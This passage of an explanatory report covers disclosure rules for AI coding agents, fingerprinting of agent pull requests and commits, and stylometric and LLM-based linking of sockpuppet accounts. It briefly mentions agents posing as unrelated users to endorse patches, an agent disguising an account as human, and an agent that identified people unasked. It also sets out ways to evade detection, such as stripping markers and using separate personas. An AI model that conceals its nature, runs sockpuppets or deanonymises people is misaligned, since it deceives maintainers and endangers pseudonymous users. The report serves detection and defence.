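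Deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system, have a separate duty. They must disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. The Dana Holt post might qualify, though a quarrel over a date library is only loosely a matter of public interest. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist who runs an agent for fun may not have this duty. It is also unclear who the provider is when a hobbyist assembles an agent from free software and a rented model. The Act's exemption for free software doesn't settle this, because it excludes systems that fall under Article 50.

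California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them in order to promote a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. Pressing a maintainer to accept a patch involves neither a sale nor an election, so an ordinary code contribution falls outside the statute. An agent that built a reputation in order to sell its services, as Kai Gritun did, comes closer to being covered, but Kai Gritun disclosed in the email offering those services that it was an AI.

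The disclosures required by either law would not show Ines who operates an account. An operator could comply by having kestrel-dev and pmarsh each announce that it is an AI, and Ines could still assume that the two agents belong to unrelated people and happen to agree.

### Counting the markers that remain

Many coding tools add a disclosure marker by default, whatever the project's rules are. The marker is text or an account label showing that the tool took part. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) has the largest count of these markers. It covers public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and reports 2,830,284 pull requests attributable to AI coding agents.

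The researchers began with a loose search that also accepted branch names as evidence. A branch is a separate copy of a project in which contributors prepare changes, and a name that begins with "codex/", for example, suggests OpenAI's Codex. This search produced 4,563,819 candidates. But users can name a branch whatever they like, so the researchers then applied a stricter test with two tiers of evidence.

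Selvanayagam and Ghaleb used two tiers of evidence. One is text that the tool produces in the body of the pull request or comment. Claude Code adds a line starting "Co-Authored-By: Claude" with an Anthropic no-reply address, while Cursor and Codex add links to their own sites. The other is a login that the tool's maker clearly controls, such as coderabbitai[bot]. They accepted either tier for some tools and required the text for others. They never accepted a branch name alone.

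The stricter test removed 1,733,535 candidates, or 38%, nearly all of which had only a branch name as evidence. Many of these may well have been the work of agents, but the researchers excluded them because they wanted the remaining attributions to be right. They don't report an outside check of those attributions' accuracy. Their comparison of the loose and strict passes tests only whether their own two methods agree, and a person can copy a marker or quote somebody else's.

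The count misses undisclosed use for several reasons. An operator can delete the line or switch it off, a tool may never have added one, and the researchers' list may not include that tool. Maintainers can also remove markers accidentally when they squash a contribution's commits into one and discard the original messages. A pull request that has lost every trace never becomes a candidate, so even the 4.56 million is not an upper limit. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb therefore describe their totals as lower bounds.

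The losses vary by type of tool. AI tools that review code mostly post from their makers' labelled accounts, and the strict test set aside only about 0.01% of their reviews. Authoring tools more often work under a user's own login, where the only evidence is a line the user can remove. Markers therefore work best for tools whose makers control the account, and worst for agents like the one that contacted Ines.

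A count like this can't show how many people comply with disclosure rules, because nobody knows how many contributions made with AI should have been disclosed. If the number of marked pull requests doubles, agents may be doing twice as much work, or a popular tool may have started adding a marker by default. TomWikiAssist, Kai Gritun and HermeneuticMind are known because somebody noticed them, so we may learn little from these cases about agents that went unnoticed.

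A marker is weak evidence for linking actions, like any other evidence of which tool was used, because the line Claude Code adds to commits contains the same address for every user. Markers also don't reliably identify the model, because different products can share a model and one product may run several. A link to a tool's site might help more if it included a task number, but usually only the user and the tool's company could open the task.

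In the same data, at least one AI tool reviewed 248,641 of the marked pull requests, and in 45,269 of those a reviewing tool was a different product from the author. Where the times were usable, the median wait for a review from a different product was 1.2 minutes. Quick second opinions from openly labelled tools are therefore ordinary, so the short gap between miraholt31's rebuttal and lbrandt-dev's endorsement would have been weak evidence on its own.

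### Whether disclosure is worth requiring

The main argument for requiring disclosure is that it takes little effort. A tool can add a line automatically, so an honest operator loses only seconds, and nobody has to hand over an identity document or submit to an investigation. One proposal, described in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, would have editors label how far AI was involved in a contribution. The proposal argues that a ban on AI text would be impossible to enforce, because AI use is already common and hard to detect, and that labels which don't shame people will encourage them to be honest.

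Anyone with something to hide would remove the marker. AISI's agent took steps to make lbrandt-dev look like an ordinary user, and it wouldn't have kept a line that exposed it. Researchers can guess the tool from the code alone, but with less certainty than a marker provides.

A disclosure rule can still be useful even if dishonest people ignore it, because it makes concealment a violation. A maintainer who later learns that an undisclosed agent opened a pull request can close it for that reason alone, without proving that anyone intended to apply pressure.

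This doesn't make a missing marker a sign of guilt. Suppose that 90% of ordinary operators leave their tool's marker in place, that only 5% of those running sockpuppets do, and that one agent contribution in a thousand belongs to a sockpuppet campaign. These numbers are invented, and rather generous to a maintainer who treats a missing marker as suspicious. Of 1,000 agent contributions, about 100 ordinary ones and roughly one from a sockpuppet would lack a marker, so about 99% of the unmarked contributions would be innocent. In practice, the unmarked contributions would also include code that people wrote by hand and had no reason to label.

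Stigma is a more serious problem, since it affects the people who comply. Matplotlib's maintainer closed crabby-rathbun's pull request because of who had submitted it. An operator who sees that, or sees an agent blocked after admitting what it is, has a reason to disclose less next time. Separating the label from the ban, as the labelling proposal and JabRef's policy both do to some degree, should help, but it probably can't remove the incentive altogether. Wolf points out that AI has made contributions easy to produce while reviewing them takes as much effort as ever, and a maintainer with more pull requests than time will be tempted to start with those that have no AI label.

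Most of these declarations also don't identify the operator. Disclosure rules can require that, as Wikipedia has for years by making bots name an operator's account. Extending the requirement to everyone on a code host would have drawbacks, because many contributors use pseudonyms for good reasons, and a public register of who runs which bots and agents would help anyone who wanted to harass them. The operator in the matplotlib case was willing to come forward only anonymously.

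A narrower rule would give Ines most of what she needs. Anyone who takes part in a discussion through more than one account, personally or through an agent, would have to disclose those accounts in the discussion. If kestrel-dev's operator wrote "pmarsh is also mine", Ines would know to discount the endorsement without learning anybody's name. Identity credentials might eventually let a site check this while keeping the name private. Until then, the rule would depend on the operator's honesty, and a code host could enforce it only for its own accounts, not the blog.

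## Telling which AI tool wrote a contribution

An operator who deletes a disclosure marker usually leaves the rest of the contribution unchanged, and the rest can be enough to recognise the tool. GitHub's Copilot, for example, used to open nearly all its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Researchers have tried to build automatic tests from such patterns. They call products like Codex and Devin "agents", so in their work recognising an agent means recognising the product.

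### Fingerprints from 41 measurements

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (January 2026), Ghaleb trained a program to tell five tools apart: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The study used 33,580 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in a paper of the same name. All the pull requests were in repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars.

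Ghaleb measured 53 features of each pull request, then dropped 12 that nearly duplicated others. The remaining 41 include the length of the commit messages, the number of bullet points in the description, how evenly the change is spread across files, and the hour of submission. The program uses XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts pull requests by a short series of questions about these features. Ghaleb trained the program on four fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every pull request had been tested. It reached an F1 score of 97.2%.

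F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of pull requests labelled "Claude Code", say, that really came from Claude Code. Recall is the share of real Claude Code pull requests that received that label. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays low if either number is low. For Claude Code, precision was 0.82 and recall 0.57, so F1 was 0.67. When the program named Claude Code it was usually right, but it missed more than two in five of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed most of those to Devin.

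An overall F1 averages the tools' scores, usually in one of two ways. A weighted average counts each tool in proportion to its number of pull requests, while a macro average counts every tool equally. The 97.2% matches the weighted average in Ghaleb's results, and the macro average of the five tools is about 0.89. The gap is large because Codex, which was easy to recognise with an F1 of 0.99, supplied 64.9% of the pull requests, while Claude Code supplied only 1.4%. If Ines suspects that kestrel-dev used Claude Code, that tool's own F1 of 0.67 is more useful to her than either average.

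### How AgenTag works

A program of this kind always returns one of the five names (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code), even if Ines gives it a pull request from a sixth tool. In August, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) presented a method that can also return "none of these". The method uses the same pull requests plus 6,618 that AIDev labels as human.

AgenTag uses a pull request's title and description, its commit messages, the lines of code it adds, and 41 measurements like those in the January study. It first removes the AI tool's own disclosures in three tiers. Suppose kestrel-dev's pull request contains a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line, a link to a session on the tool's website, and a sentence beginning "Claude found that the parser". The first tier deletes the co-author line and similar trailers (standard lines at the end of a commit message). The second deletes the line with the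 link and any headings from the tool maker's template. The third deletes the word "Claude" from the sentence but keeps the rest, because the wording around the name is part of the style that AgenTag measures. It also deletes the same names used as ordinary words, such as "cursor" in a change to a database, so AgenTag may slightly understate how recognisable the tools are.

The next step is embedding, which turns text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare texts by distance. A small language model converts the title, the description and the commit messages into 384 numbers each, and another model does the same for the code. AgenTag can use any of these lists alone or join several with the 41 measurements into one list.

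Distances between these raw lists depend on subject as well as style, so two pull requests about leap years may be close together even if different tools wrote them. Contrastive training is meant to correct this. A small neural network compresses each list to 128 numbers, and training adjusts the network so that pull requests from the same tool move closer together and those from different tools move apart.

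AgenTag then averages the positions of each tool's training examples. The average is the tool's centroid, and there is one centroid per tool. To identify a new pull request, AgenTag finds its position x and computes the cosine similarity with each centroid c,

similarity = (x · c) / (|x| |c|),

where x · c is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |x| and |c| are the lists' lengths as arrows in space. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a pull request scored 0.8 with Devin's centroid and less with all the others, AgenTag would name Devin.

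AgenTag uses open-set recognition, so when the highest similarity falls below a chosen threshold, it reports an unseen tool instead of the closest known one. Someone can later add that tool by collecting ten pull requests known to come from it and averaging their positions into a new centroid, without retraining the network.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Using all the text and the 41 measurements, AgenTag reached a weighted F1 of 0.957 and a macro F1 of 0.840. XGBoost, using only the measurements, scored 0.954 and 0.854 on the same task. AgenTag's added complexity therefore does little to help identify known tools, and the reason to use it is mostly to handle unseen ones.

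Almost all the useful information was in the prose. In a more balanced sample, with at most 2,500 pull requests per tool, the title, description and commit messages gave a weighted F1 of 0.890, while code alone gave 0.589. Adding code to everything else lowered the score slightly, from 0.909 to 0.907. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and none did much better. AgenTag reads only the first 4,000 characters of added code, so these results may understate what code could contribute, but simple counts without that limit did even worse. Ghaleb suggests that the tools all produce conventional code and differ more in how they describe it. Studies of human programmers, by contrast, have generally found code style to be the stronger clue.

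The effect of removing markers varied greatly by tool. The scores below use text alone, with the tools in their original proportions.

| Tool | Share of pull requests | F1 without markers | F1 with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 64.9% | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| GitHub Copilot | 14.8% | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Devin | 14.4% | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 0.739 | 0.832 |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 0.446 | 0.717 |
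| Weighted average | | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Macro average | | 0.803 | 0.894 |

Claude Code's score of 0.717 is partly circular. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, so AIDev could identify them without using the text. Claude Code works under the user's account, and AIDev could find its pull requests only by the trailer it adds. A program given the trailer is therefore given the label it is supposed to predict, so 0.446 is a fairer estimate of how recognisable Claude Code is from its habits. The lower score is a problem for somebody in Ines's position, because she would want to identify tools that work under ordinary accounts.

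A trailer can also be mistaken for a writing style. If a tool writes the commit message "Fix leap-day parsing" and then adds a co-author line, a program that counts lines will record a multi-line message, even though the tool composed only one line. In the unedited data, the average share of multi-line commits was 0.84 for Devin and 0.55 for Copilot. After Ghaleb removed the markers, it fell to 0.28 and 0.02. An analyst who deletes the trailer from the text but still takes measurements from the original would attribute to Devin a habit of writing multi-line messages that comes mostly from its template, and would expect the habit to continue after an operator turns the trailer off.

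This casts some doubt on the January results. The share of multi-line commits was by far the most influential measurement in that study, and the paper doesn't describe removing markers first. It also concluded that Codex wrote unusually extensive multi-line messages. AgenTag found the opposite. Codex's messages were the shortest, with a median of 35 characters, and the program had recognised Codex by what it left out. An importance score shows that a measurement helped separate the tools, but not whether a particular tool scored high or low on it. With the trailers removed, Claude Code's messages were the longest, with a median of 231 characters against 58 for the next tool.

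### New repositories, later dates and unseen tools

Ordinary cross-validation can overstate performance because the training data may include other pull requests from the same repository. Ghaleb therefore repeated the text-only test on repositories that were absent from the training data. Weighted F1 fell from 0.947 to 0.900 and macro F1 from about 0.81 to 0.74. Training on the earliest 70% of pull requests and testing on the latest 30% gave a weighted F1 of 0.933 and a macro F1 of 0.749. The score for Claude Code fell to 0.43 on the later pull requests, although the whole dataset covers only about seven months. Programming language had a larger effect, with macro F1 ranging from 0.433 on HTML to 0.713 on Rust when the training data had no examples in that language.

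AgenTag separated AI from human pull requests fairly well. On equal numbers of each, it scored 0.89 with all its inputs and 0.85 with the title and description alone. Differences between the repositories that supplied the two groups could explain part of these scores. When Ghaleb used only repositories that contained both kinds, and tested on repositories left out of training, the score from the title and description was 0.81. The human labels were also imperfect, since 334 of the 6,618 pull requests labelled human (5%) contained an explicit sign of an AI tool.

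To test open-set recognition, Ghaleb trained AgenTag on four tools and showed it the fifth, repeating this for each tool. AgenTag's average AUC was 0.84. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a random example from the target group above a random example from the other group, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A score of 0.84 is useful for deciding which pull requests a person should look at, but too weak to establish authorship on its own.

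Adding the missing tool from ten examples gave a macro F1 of 0.674 across all five tools, well below the 0.840 with full training. The new tool's own F1 averaged 0.551. A simpler version without contrastive training recognised the new tool better, at 0.612, but partly by assigning it pull requests that belonged to the tools already in the training data, which an evaluation of the new tool alone would have missed.

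### Commits without signatures

AgenTag classifies whole pull requests, but maintainers and researchers often need to classify a single commit, and many commits never pass through a pull request. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a program can recognise an AI agent's commit after its signature is gone. The method labels a commit "agent" or "human" but does not identify the tool.

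The researchers collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories, including human commits from before AI assistants. The most recent period ran from June 2025 to August 2026. They labelled commits by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules using known accounts and the Claude Code trailer. They left out Codex because these methods couldn't identify its commits. They counted a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of an AI tool or bot. They then masked the signatures, trained several programs, and tested them on repositories not used in training.

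Message length separated the groups most clearly. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages from the same period. The best program, which weighted words by how distinctive they were, reached an AUC of 0.859. XGBoost with 32 measurements reached 0.792. A version that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed reached 0.789, so the other measurements added little.

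These scores look close to AgenTag's, but Horikawa and colleagues also reported what happens when agent commits are rare. Agents wrote 5.9% of the commits in the main test set. At the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, the best program had a precision of 0.332 and a recall of about 0.50. In 10,000 such commits, roughly 590 would be by agents. The program would flag about 880 commits, of which about 290 would be by agents and about 590 would be labeled human. A few of those labeled human may be undisclosed AI work, which would make the true precision somewhat higher, but nobody knows how many. AgenTag's 0.89 came from a test with equal numbers of AI and human contributions, so it doesn't show how often a flag would be wrong when AI contributions are rare.

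The researchers also compared agent commits with human ones of similar size from the same repository, month and programming language. For Claude Code, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, which is close to guessing, and the word-based program's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. For Copilot, the AUCs stayed higher, at about 0.69 and 0.74. A person who writes long commit messages therefore risks being mistaken for Claude Code, and an operator could hide much of the signal by asking the agent for short messages. Human messages have also grown longer since AI assistants appeared, so the difference may already be shrinking.

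Tools absent from training were harder to detect. XGBoost's AUC was 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot when each was left out of training, while the word-based program's AUC for Claude Code was only 0.524. Setting the threshold was a bigger problem than ranking the commits. When the researchers set XGBoost's threshold using the other tools, it detected 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

Performance also changed with the tools' templates. For a program trained only on data from June 2025 and never retrained, the AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, fell to 0.61 in May 2026 and recovered to 0.78 in August. During the slump, fewer Copilot messages contained an "Initial plan" line: 8.8% in April, compared with 26.3% in February. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that this may explain the drop, because the masking had not removed these lines and they acted as a signature.

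None of the three studies tests whether its method can detect operators who deliberately hide their use of AI. Removing a known signature doesn't fully test this, because an operator who wants to pass as a human may also edit the messages or tell the tool to write plainly. Ghaleb leaves tests of deliberate evasion to future work.

### Two strangers with the same tool

Even if these methods never made a mistake, they couldn't tell apart two strangers who both use Codex. None of the studies tested whether a program can distinguish between two operators of the same tool, so their scores don't measure how well anyone can link accounts.

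The January data give a sense of how often unrelated contributions would match. Squaring each tool's share and adding the results gives the chance that two pull requests drawn at random come from the same tool:

0.649² + 0.148² + 0.144² + 0.046² + 0.014² ≈ 0.47.

Nearly half of all random pairs would match, mostly because Codex is so common. A match is stronger evidence when the tool is rare among the people who might have made the contribution.

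It is difficult to establish how common each tool is. Claude Code looks rare in AIDev, with 1.4% of the pull requests in these studies. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched commits instead. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in the full AIDev dataset but only 843 recognisable commits in theirs, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. They explain that Codex's work usually arrives through pull requests whose commits the project squashes into one, which removes the tool's signature, whereas Claude Code tends to commit directly. An investigator who relied on AIDev for Claude Code's rarity could greatly overestimate how strongly its use on two accounts links them.

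Strangers who contribute to the same project may look even more alike, because their tools may follow the same instructions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories contain an instruction file for coding tools, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Ghaleb lists such files among the factors that can alter a tool's style. If Ines's library has a file that asks for short descriptions and a particular commit format, every contributor whose tool follows it will share those habits. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would make false links within a project more likely and could make one operator look different in two projects.

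A mismatch doesn't rule out a shared operator either, because many developers use more than one tool. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which 66% named Claude Code and 59% named GitHub Copilot. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 25% named both.

The same tool's work can look different depending on whether it opens pull requests or commits directly. Khosravani and Mockus sorted Devin's work by the type of change it declared. New features made up 45% of its pull requests but only 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its direct commits. The two samples came from different repositories, but the researchers think the reversal is too large for that to explain.

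Some mismatches will be errors by the program. In the January study, its recall for Claude Code was 0.57. If its errors were independent, it would label two Claude Code pull requests both correctly only about a third of the time.

These tests also don't cover most of the contacts in Ines's case, because the studies didn't train their programs on discussion comments or blog posts. Comments and posts may well contain similar habits, but a program's score on pull requests isn't evidence that it would be accurate on a four-sentence comment.

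Identifying the tool may still show that a contributor broke a project's disclosure rule, and it suggests which company might hold records of the session.

### Tools since July 2025

Ghaleb's two studies use pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, so their scores apply to versions of the tools that are now more than a year old. The mix of tools has changed a great deal since then. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces of AI coding tools in at least 72% of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. Claude Code was the most common tool, appearing about three times as often as Copilot, and OpenCode, Amp and Kiro were more popular than in older projects. Their charts cover 47 tools, whereas Ghaleb's programs can identify five after full training.

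Open-set recognition matters more as more tools come into use, but it helps little with linking. Ideally, it would label contributions from an agent like crabby-rathbun, which apparently ran on OpenClaw, as "unseen". Two contributions with that label may come from different tools, because the label only means that neither resembles contributions from known tools.

Training data may also be getting worse, because AI work without a signature gets labelled as human. Robbes and colleagues found that the median commit labelled human added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. They consider a real change of that size implausible and suspect that AI wrote many of these commits. A program trained on such labels would learn to classify some AI work as human.

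Training on newer data can recover some of the lost performance. On data from August 2026, Horikawa and colleagues' word-based program had an AUC of 0.631 for Claude Code when trained only on June 2025, and 0.801 when trained on everything through July 2026. For Copilot, XGBoost showed no clear gain from the longer history. These figures measure how well the programs separate agents from humans. None of the three studies tested telling one current tool from another.

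## Telling whether two accounts have the same author

A shared tool is weak evidence of a shared operator, so Ines could next compare how kestrel-dev and pmarsh write and what they write about. Stylometry, which identifies authors from measurable habits of writing or coding, has methods for this. Its modern form dates from the early 1960s, when the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace determined who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers (*Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*, 2012). Most of the evidence since then also concerns people who wrote their own text, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to agents.

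### Choosing from a list and comparing two samples

Stylometrists distinguish authorship attribution from authorship verification. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) defines attribution as picking the author of a text from a small pool of possible authors. *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025) describes verification as a yes-or-no decision about whether the same person wrote two documents. Ines needs verification because she has no list of suspects.

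A verification program measures both texts, for example by counting common words or short runs of letters, and works out how similar they are. It then compares how often texts by one author are that similar with how often texts by different authors are. Some programs report the result as a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = log [ P(similarity | same author) / P(similarity | different authors) ].

A positive value favours one author and a negative value favours two. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of same-author pairs are as similar as kestrel-dev and pmarsh, but only 3% of pairs by different people who wrote by hand are. The ratio is 10, which is decent evidence of one author. If 25% of pairs of strangers who both use Claude are equally similar, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the evidence is almost worthless. A program calibrated on human writing can therefore wrongly attribute the work of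 two people who use the same model to one author.

### What the methods achieve on humans

In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested their methods with 100,000 candidate authors, when earlier work had managed about 300. They gave a program three posts from a blog and had it look for the rest of that blog among 100,000 others. Its first guess was right about 20% of the time, and the correct blog was among its top 20 guesses about 35% of the time. When the program could decline to answer, more than 80% of its guesses were right, but it found only about 10% of the blogs, half as many as before.

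Attribution was more accurate for code, though with fewer candidates. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam et al., 2015) identified the right programmer 94% of the time among 1,600 candidates and 98% among 250. The samples came from a programming contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so the task a program performed couldn't identify its author.

Neural networks have since replaced many of the hand-picked measurements. More importantly, language models can also use what people reveal about themselves. Stylometrists usually try to exclude this information because two strangers may write about the same topic.

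### Deanonymisation with language models

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a pipeline that matches pseudonymous accounts to real people or to each other. It has four steps:

1. Extract: a language model reads an account's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as a job, a city, interests or habits of writing.
2. Search: the program embeds each summary and retrieves the closest candidates.
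3. Reason: a language model picks the best match from this shortlist or rejects them all. In some of the tests a stronger model then checks the chosen pair.
4. Calibrate: the program scores its confidence in each match, so that the user can discard those below a threshold.

The researchers tested their pipeline on 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, so the correct matches were known. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News side, and the pipeline then had to find each person's account among about 89,000. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. Search alone found 4.4%, and a method adapted from earlier work on matching film ratings found 0.1%. With the threshold lowered so that 90% of matches were right, the full pipeline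 found about 54%.

Another test split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a general film community and those from several smaller ones, then reduced each half to the user's opinions of films. Recall was only 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. It depended heavily on how many films the user had mentioned in both halves. At 90% precision, the pipeline matched 3.1% of users with one such film and 48.1% of those with ten or more. This lowers Ines's chances of finding a match, since pmarsh has posted only one comment.

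The last test is closest to linking an old account to a new one. The researchers split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later halves, leaving out a year in between, and compared 5,000 earlier halves with 10,000 later ones. The pipeline found about a third of the matches at 99% precision.

Lermen and colleagues accept that these tests may overstate recall. People who publicly link to their LinkedIn profile probably aren't trying hard to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account are more alike than a main account and a secret one.

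Most of the tests also assume that every account has a match to find. In practice, most newcomers to a project have no second account there. The researchers give a formula for how this affects precision:

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. Of those accounts, TPR is the share that the program matches to the right person, and FMR is the share that it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match for which it names somebody anyway. Suppose a program has a TPR of 50% and an FMR and FPIR of 5% each. If every account has a match, 91% of the matches it reports are right. If only one account in 100 has a match, 9% are right.

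Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report that at 90% precision they could still find about 9% of matches when only one account in 10,000 had a match. I am cautious about this figure. That precision requires the program to wrongly name somebody for only about one unmatched account in a million. The test included about 5,000 such accounts, and finding no errors among them can't establish a rate that low. The researchers themselves say the estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

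### The harm to people with pseudonyms

The same tools expose people who have good reasons to hide. Lermen and colleagues mention activists, whistleblowers and survivors of abuse, whom a government or a stalker could now look for cheaply. In a separate experiment, they gave an AI agent web search and an edited summary of a Hacker News user's posts. It correctly named 226 of 338 people at $1 to $4 per person, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. They also tried it on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. As far as the researchers could judge by hand, it named 9 of 33 correctly and 2 wrongly.

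An agent may identify people without being asked to. In one test in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent using Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when given an innocently framed task that didn't ask for an identity. When the task did ask for one, GPT-5 identified the right person in 19 of 20.

Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and suggest that platforms limit bulk access to user data. They doubt that model providers can block such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking. A maintainer who ran this pipeline on every suspicious newcomer would accuse some bystanders and unmask some honest contributors whose names she doesn't need.

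### What changes when an agent writes the text

Agents make it harder to verify whether two accounts have the same author. Unrelated operators use the same models, so their accounts look alike, and one operator can make its own accounts look different by giving each agent its own persona.

Two accounts that run on the same model may share its writing habits even if their personas are quite different. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports a classifier that identified which model had written a political analysis, even though the models were writing in assigned roles. Its macro F1 was 0.978, but the test had only 24 held-out statements.

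Agents can also have a recognisable writing style. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, trained a program to identify which of 50 accounts had written a text. It was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook, the social network for agents, and 45.8% of the time on Reddit, compared with 2% for guessing. Because some Moltbook agents post very heavily, the researchers repeated the test with ten texts from each account, and accuracy was still higher on Moltbook, at 80.0% against 30.4%. To check that the program wasn't just recognising favourite subjects, they also tested it with eight measurements of style, such as sentence length and the rate of questions. Accuracy dropped to 48.6% for Moltbook and 14.7% for Reddit.

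Goyal and colleagues suggest that fixed prompts or settings help keep an agent's writing consistent. I think their result suggests that agents are harder to link than people when one operator uses several personas. If kestrel-dev and pmarsh have different persona files, each may be very consistent and easy to tell from the other, and a verification program would report two authors. The researchers had no access to prompts or models and didn't test whether accounts with one operator resemble each other.

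Imitating a particular person seems harder than inventing a persona. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested language models' imitations of real authors, using four kinds of prompt and three collections of text, including Enron emails and Twitter posts. Six verification methods rejected the great majority of the imitations. If an operator told an agent to write like Ines, these methods would probably reject the result. But one side of each comparison was a human's own writing, so the study doesn't show what happens when agents wrote both samples.

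### What agents pick up from their owners

If an operator's habits carried over to all of their agents, an investigator might use those habits to link the agents. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this carryover on Moltbook, where an owner claims an agent by posting a verification message on Twitter (now X).

The researchers collected 86,497 posts by 20,894 agents from the site's first week. Of those agents, 17,745 had a linked Twitter account. They took up to ten recent tweets from each owner, removed the verification messages, and dropped owner-agent pairs without enough text, which left 10,659 pairs.

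The researchers measured 43 features of each owner's and each agent's writing, covering topics, values, emotions and style. For each feature, they then calculated a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of the owners matches the ranking of their agents. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they have no consistent relation.

| Group | Features with a significant correlation | Strongest of these |
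|---|---|---|
| Topics | 5 of 6 | Cryptocurrency, 0.166 |
| Values | 6 of 7 | Political leaning as rated by a language model, 0.061 |
| Feelings | 10 of 12 | Share of negative wording, 0.153 |
| Style | 16 of 18 | Share of capital letters, 0.174 |

Owners who wrote longer tweets tended to have agents that wrote longer posts (0.139), and owners who used words like "they" more often tended to have agents that did the same (0.142). Joy, fear, internet slang and hashtags did not clearly transfer from owner to agent. The median across all 43 features was 0.067, so most of these effects are very small.

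The correlations between agents and their owners are probably not due to chance. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the agents among the owners 10,000 times, all 37 significant correlations were higher than the shuffled pairs would produce. People who tweet about cryptocurrency might share a style, so the researchers also shuffled agents only among pairs with the same mix of topics. Of the 30 correlations outside the topics group, 28 were still higher than the shuffled pairs would produce. Some "agents" might also have been owners posting by hand, so the researchers removed the 2,142 accounts with the most irregular gaps between posts. After that, 32 of the 37 correlations were still significant.

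The cause of these correlations is less clear. Among agents with no public biography, 33 of the 37 correlations remained, and pairs that matched on one group of features tended to match on others. Luo and colleagues think the best explanation is that agents absorb their owners' habits through everyday use. But they couldn't see the private instruction files, and they acknowledge that one thorough file written by the owner could produce the same pattern. The cause matters for linking because an operator can write a new instruction file for each sockpuppet, and a fresh agent used only for the sockpuppet would have no everyday history to absorb.

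Two of the paper's supporting claims are doubtful. The researchers state in the introduction that the tweets all predate the agents, which would rule out agents influencing their owners, but they collected the latest tweets without that restriction. They also compare their correlations with a figure of 0.10–0.15 for one person's style across platforms, but the work they cite for that figure is about how speakers adapt to each other in dialogue.

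Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *Form Without Function*, that agents rarely inherit their creators' identity. They found only a 1.9% overlap between how owners and agents describe themselves. This comparison appears to use profile biographies, where a founder writes "building" and an agent writes "here to help". The posts of owners and their agents could still weakly resemble each other.

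### Whether the resemblance could identify an owner

Luo and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how well a program could pick an agent's owner from a list, which they didn't test. They combined all 43 features into one similarity score for each pair, where 0 means no overall resemblance. The true pairs averaged 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.253. If mismatched pairs average 0 with the same spread, and the scores follow a bell curve, the real owner would score higher than a random stranger about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a list of all 10,659 owners, some 4,500 strangers would typically score higher than the real one.

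Weighting the features better or using more than ten tweets would improve on this result. But the result is a correlation across a population, so it isn't a sound basis for deciding who owns a particular agent.

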